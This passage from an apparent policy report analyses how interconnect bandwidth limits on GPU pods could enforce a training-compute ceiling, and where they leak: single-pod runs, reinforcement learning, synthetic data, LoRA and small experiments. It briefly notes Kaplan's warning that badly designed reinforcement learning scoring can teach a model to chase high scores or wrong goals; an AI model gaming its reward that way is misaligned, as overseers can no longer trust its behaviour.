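The slowdowns in the previous sections apply to models that many pods train together. If a single pod trains a model, an interconnect limit does not slow the training, however low the parties set the cap.

### What one pod can do alone

A pod of 128 H100s, each performing 400 trillion FLOP per second, manages

128 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 5.1 × 10^16 FLOP per second

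or about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP a day. The table compares this pod with three newer or larger systems. A rack of 72 GB200s counts as 180 H100s. The 576-chip column assumes that each chip in Nvidia's planned system is as fast as a GB200, and the last column counts each of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 H100s.

| Size of the run | 128 H100s | 72 GB200s | 576 chips | 9,000 TPUv7s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
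| 10^22 FLOP | 2.3 days | 1.6 days | 5 hours | 20 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | 23 days | 16 days | 2 days | 3 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 226 days | 161 days | 20 days | 34 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.2 years | 4.4 years | 201 days | 14 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 62 years | 44 years | 5.5 years | 140 days |

An interconnect limit with pods of 128 H100s is suited to a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP or more, because no single pod could do that much computation in a useful time. In 740 days, the longest run Rahman considers worthwhile, one pod could do 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3's main training run. To keep a pod below the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP over the same period, the parties would have to limit it to 39 H100s.

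The last column shows that a training run of 10^26 FLOP could finish inside a single Google pod in under five months, so an agreement couldn't treat the whole pod as one unit.

### How better algorithms change the result

These times are for a fixed amount of computation, but the amount a developer needs for a given capability keeps falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, and then fitted

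capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

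e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This is twice the rate that Scher and Thiergart used. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no improvement) to 50, mainly because the three generations give different values of k. Llama 3.1 alone implies a 20-fold yearly gain, which Ho and colleagues regard with some suspicion.

The next table shows how long a pod of 128 H100s would need to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms.

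| Years of progress before the run starts | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62 years | 62 years |
| 1 | 21 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 2.3 years | 3.4 months |

Small runs may not benefit as much as large ones. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate at every scale because they didn't have enough data to test whether it varies. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, studied much smaller runs, of up to 10^19 FLOP. They combined model designs published in different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same period. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. At that rate, the pod would still need nine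 years for the run in the last row.

Patel and Han tested only public methods and only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The leading companies may be improving faster. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An agreement that restricted research would presumably slow this progress.

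Scher and Thiergart prefer to respond to more efficient hardware and software by making pods smaller, but this can't continue for long. If a pod of 39 H100s is small enough today, the equivalent pod in a year would have 13 with threefold annual progress, or six or seven with sixfold. Serving Llama 3.1 405B takes about ten H100s, so at either rate, within two years pods would be too small to serve a model of that size.

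### What recent models needed

Outsiders had to guess how much computation Anthropic used to train its models until December 2026, when the company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

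*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum comment, says the totals include reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation. A reply points out that the word "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more.

The disclosure is less of a problem for an interconnect limit than the comment suggests. Training a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still take a pod of 128 H100s 31 years, so such models remain out of reach for a single pod today. The disclosure does weaken any agreement with a high compute ceiling. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even if inspectors enforced it perfectly.

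### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as a large amount of inference and a small amount of conventional training. They list it as a weakness of interconnect limits but didn't test it.

AI companies rarely publish how they divide their computation between generating answers and training on them, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about 6. Developers often train on only some of the answers, because many would improve the model little. Generation also uses the chips less efficiently. The last column assumes, as in Scher and Thiergart's earlier illustration, that training reaches 40% of a chip's maximum speed and generation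 reaches 20%.

| Share of the answers used for training | Writing's share of the FLOP | Writing's share of the chip time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 25% | 40% |
| A quarter | 57% | 73% |
| A sixteenth | 84% | 91% |

An interconnect limit permits a pod to generate text for training, because generating text is inference. Text enters and leaves the pod at about the same rate whether a customer or a training program receives the answers, so a verifier can't tell from the volume of traffic what the text is for.

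The bandwidth limit still restricts other parts of the process. If the training step uses several pods, they have to exchange gradients. The pods that write the answers also need the model's latest weights from time to time, and sending Llama's at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days. For reinforcement learning, the rules on loading models over a fast link therefore matter at least as much as the bandwidth limit. This strengthens the case for a trusted server that admits only approved weights.

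How much this matters depends on how much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, and the leading companies disagree about that. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared this loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

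| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, so most of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 must come from later stages. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored well below o3. Three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

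Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates a model's capabilities and that reinforcement learning draws them out. For example, OpenAI built its reasoning models after noticing that GPT-4 could already make good use of written-out reasoning. If he is right, a limit on pretraining also limits what reinforcement learning can achieve later.

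The two views have similar consequences for an agreement signed now. Developers already have strong pretrained models, and nobody knows how much more ability reinforcement learning could draw out of them. Recent history suggests it could be a lot. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best capability score has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024, around when companies began to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, but it fits Kaplan's figures.

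Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed scoring can teach a model to seek a high score for its own sake or pursue the wrong goals. He was responding to a proposal for voluntary limits based on pretraining loss. An interconnect limit would create the same incentive, since it slows pretraining much more than reinforcement learning.

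### Synthetic data

*Synthetic data* is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 8 billion weights:

writing: 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

Writing the text is all inference and takes 94% of the computation. One pod of 128 H100s could do the training in 11 days without sending gradients to other pods. An agreement would have to specify whether the writing counts towards the ceiling. If it doesn't, the official total would include only 6% of the computation behind the new model. Ho and colleagues had the same problem when they measured algorithmic progress. They left out *distilled* models, which learn from a larger model's output, because the computation reported for the final training run may not explain their abilities.

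If writing the text does count, bandwidth readings won't help the verifier add it up. The verifier would need records of what the operator did with the text, and these are harder to check than a cable.

### Fine-tuning and small experiments

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adjusts an existing model without changing most of its numbers. A model's weights form large tables. For each table W that LoRA adjusts, it leaves W as it is and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product is added to it:

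adjusted table = W + B × A

A table in Llama with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns contains 268 million weights. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, together they contain only 524,288 weights, 1/512 as many. The gradient shrinks by the same factor. The same reduction across all of Llama would cut the gradient from 810 GB to about 1.6 GB.

Ordinary data parallelism with LoRA would then need about 256 MB/s for each pod, which is still 2,000 times the proposed cap. The cap would slow LoRA training severely, but much less than it would slow full training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want researchers to find out whether LoRA could replace full training from scratch, because their analysis assumes developers train all the weights.

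Most fine-tuning wouldn't need several pods. A pod of 128 H100s could train all of Llama's weights on another billion tokens in about 13 hours, and would take 23 days to reach the draft agreement's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP. An interconnect limit doesn't measure work done within a single pod, so the parties would have to check that work by other means, such as re-running it or reviewing the code.

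Research experiments can be smaller still. Many of the innovations in the analysis Scher cites needed no more than 10^21 FLOP, which a pod of 128 H100s could do in five and a half hours, or about 1,600 times a year. The result of an experiment may be a few numbers and a paragraph of text, which would pass under any cap that allows inference. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that progress in algorithms may make controls on computing power less effective. An interconnect limit would slow this research mainly when a team needed to test its idea in a large model.

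Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that AI companies use much of their computing for experiments rather than final training runs. They didn't test any of these experiments, so it isn't clear how the traffic would compare with that of ordinary inference.

### Whether the limit would slow AI development enough

Scher and Thiergart expected to revise the limit as methods changed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that it may not work against reinforcement learning or LoRA, but still call it a promising approach, partly because it doesn't interfere with other checks. A cheater could train for longer, but they don't consider this a serious problem, since a reasonable limit would make a run take about 100 times as long.

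Joshua Clymer argued in 2026 that restricting communication might not slow AI training much, especially reinforcement learning.

The two sides are partly discussing different activities. The hundredfold slowdown was calculated for pretraining one large model across many pods, and the evidence for it is fairly good. Clymer's doubt concerns AI development as a whole, including reinforcement learning, specialised models and small experiments. Kaplan's figures support that doubt, because they show large gains from a stage that consists mostly of permitted work. But nobody has measured how much a cap would slow reinforcement learning on a large model, so neither side can give a reliable number.

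### Accounting, memory wipes and more exact re-running

Clymer proposes three stronger checks, and thinks any one of them would probably make training impractical with current algorithms:

- The verifier accounts for more than 95% of the pods' computation or memory.
- The operator wipes the pods' memory every few minutes.
- Re-running leaves less than 0.01% of the output unexplained.

The first check, *proof of work*, is a demanding form of compute accounting. The verifier re-runs a sample of the declared requests, measures the chip time they take and uses it to estimate the total for all of them. *Proof of memory* does the same with gigabytes instead of chip-hours. Clymer chose 95% because a state might have about 5% of its chips in secret data centres, so a smaller unexplained share in the declared ones would add little to its hidden computing power.

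Current methods fall just short of this standard. The honest operator in the earlier example could account for only 91% of its chip-hours, and the best result using power readings left 5.9% of a chip's capacity unexplained.

Even 95% would not be enough without a limit on interconnect bandwidth. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5% comes to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, more than Llama's training run used. The limit would make it much harder to combine that capacity into one run, so the two checks work better together than alone.

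A memory wipe removes anything a pod has stored that the operator didn't declare, including partly trained models. It could work like this:

1. The verifier sends a seed, and the chips use it to fill their memory with random-looking data that takes some effort to compute.
2. The verifier asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. A chip can answer quickly only if it has really stored the data.
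3. The verifier computes the same pieces from the seed and compares them.
4. The operator reloads its approved model over a fast link.

The wipe has to be almost complete. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 TB of memory, and 0.01% of that is 1 GB, enough for a small model. The verifier would have to request about 30,000 pieces of the data to have a 95% chance of noticing that 0.01% of it is missing. The wipe would also have to cover disks and any memory in the chips' firmware that isn't normally visible.

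Frequent wipes would burden honest operators. Reloading Llama at 400 Gb/s takes 16 seconds, so wiping every five minutes would take up about 5% of a pod's time, not counting the time to fill and check the memory. Each wipe would also delete the KV caches, so the pod would have to reread every conversation in progress. The fast link would have to open every few minutes instead of every 48 hours, so the verifier would need a reliable way to restrict it to incoming, approved weights. Clymer himself says wipes may be impractical.

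The third check requires about a hundredfold improvement, because current re-running prototypes leave around 1% of the output unexplained. Exactly repeatable inference, like DeepSeek's, would help most.

When Clymer first wrote, he knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards. He later added that developing them at short notice looked feasible, and that proof of memory and more exact re-running were probably workable. He guesses that developers would then need at least a year to find algorithms that could train under such checks, if any exist. Governments could use that time to build more robust security into the chips.

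That estimate assumes that AI systems aren't already speeding up the research. But thezvi reports that METR thinks AI systems probably account for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a year may be too optimistic unless the agreement also restricts what existing models work on.
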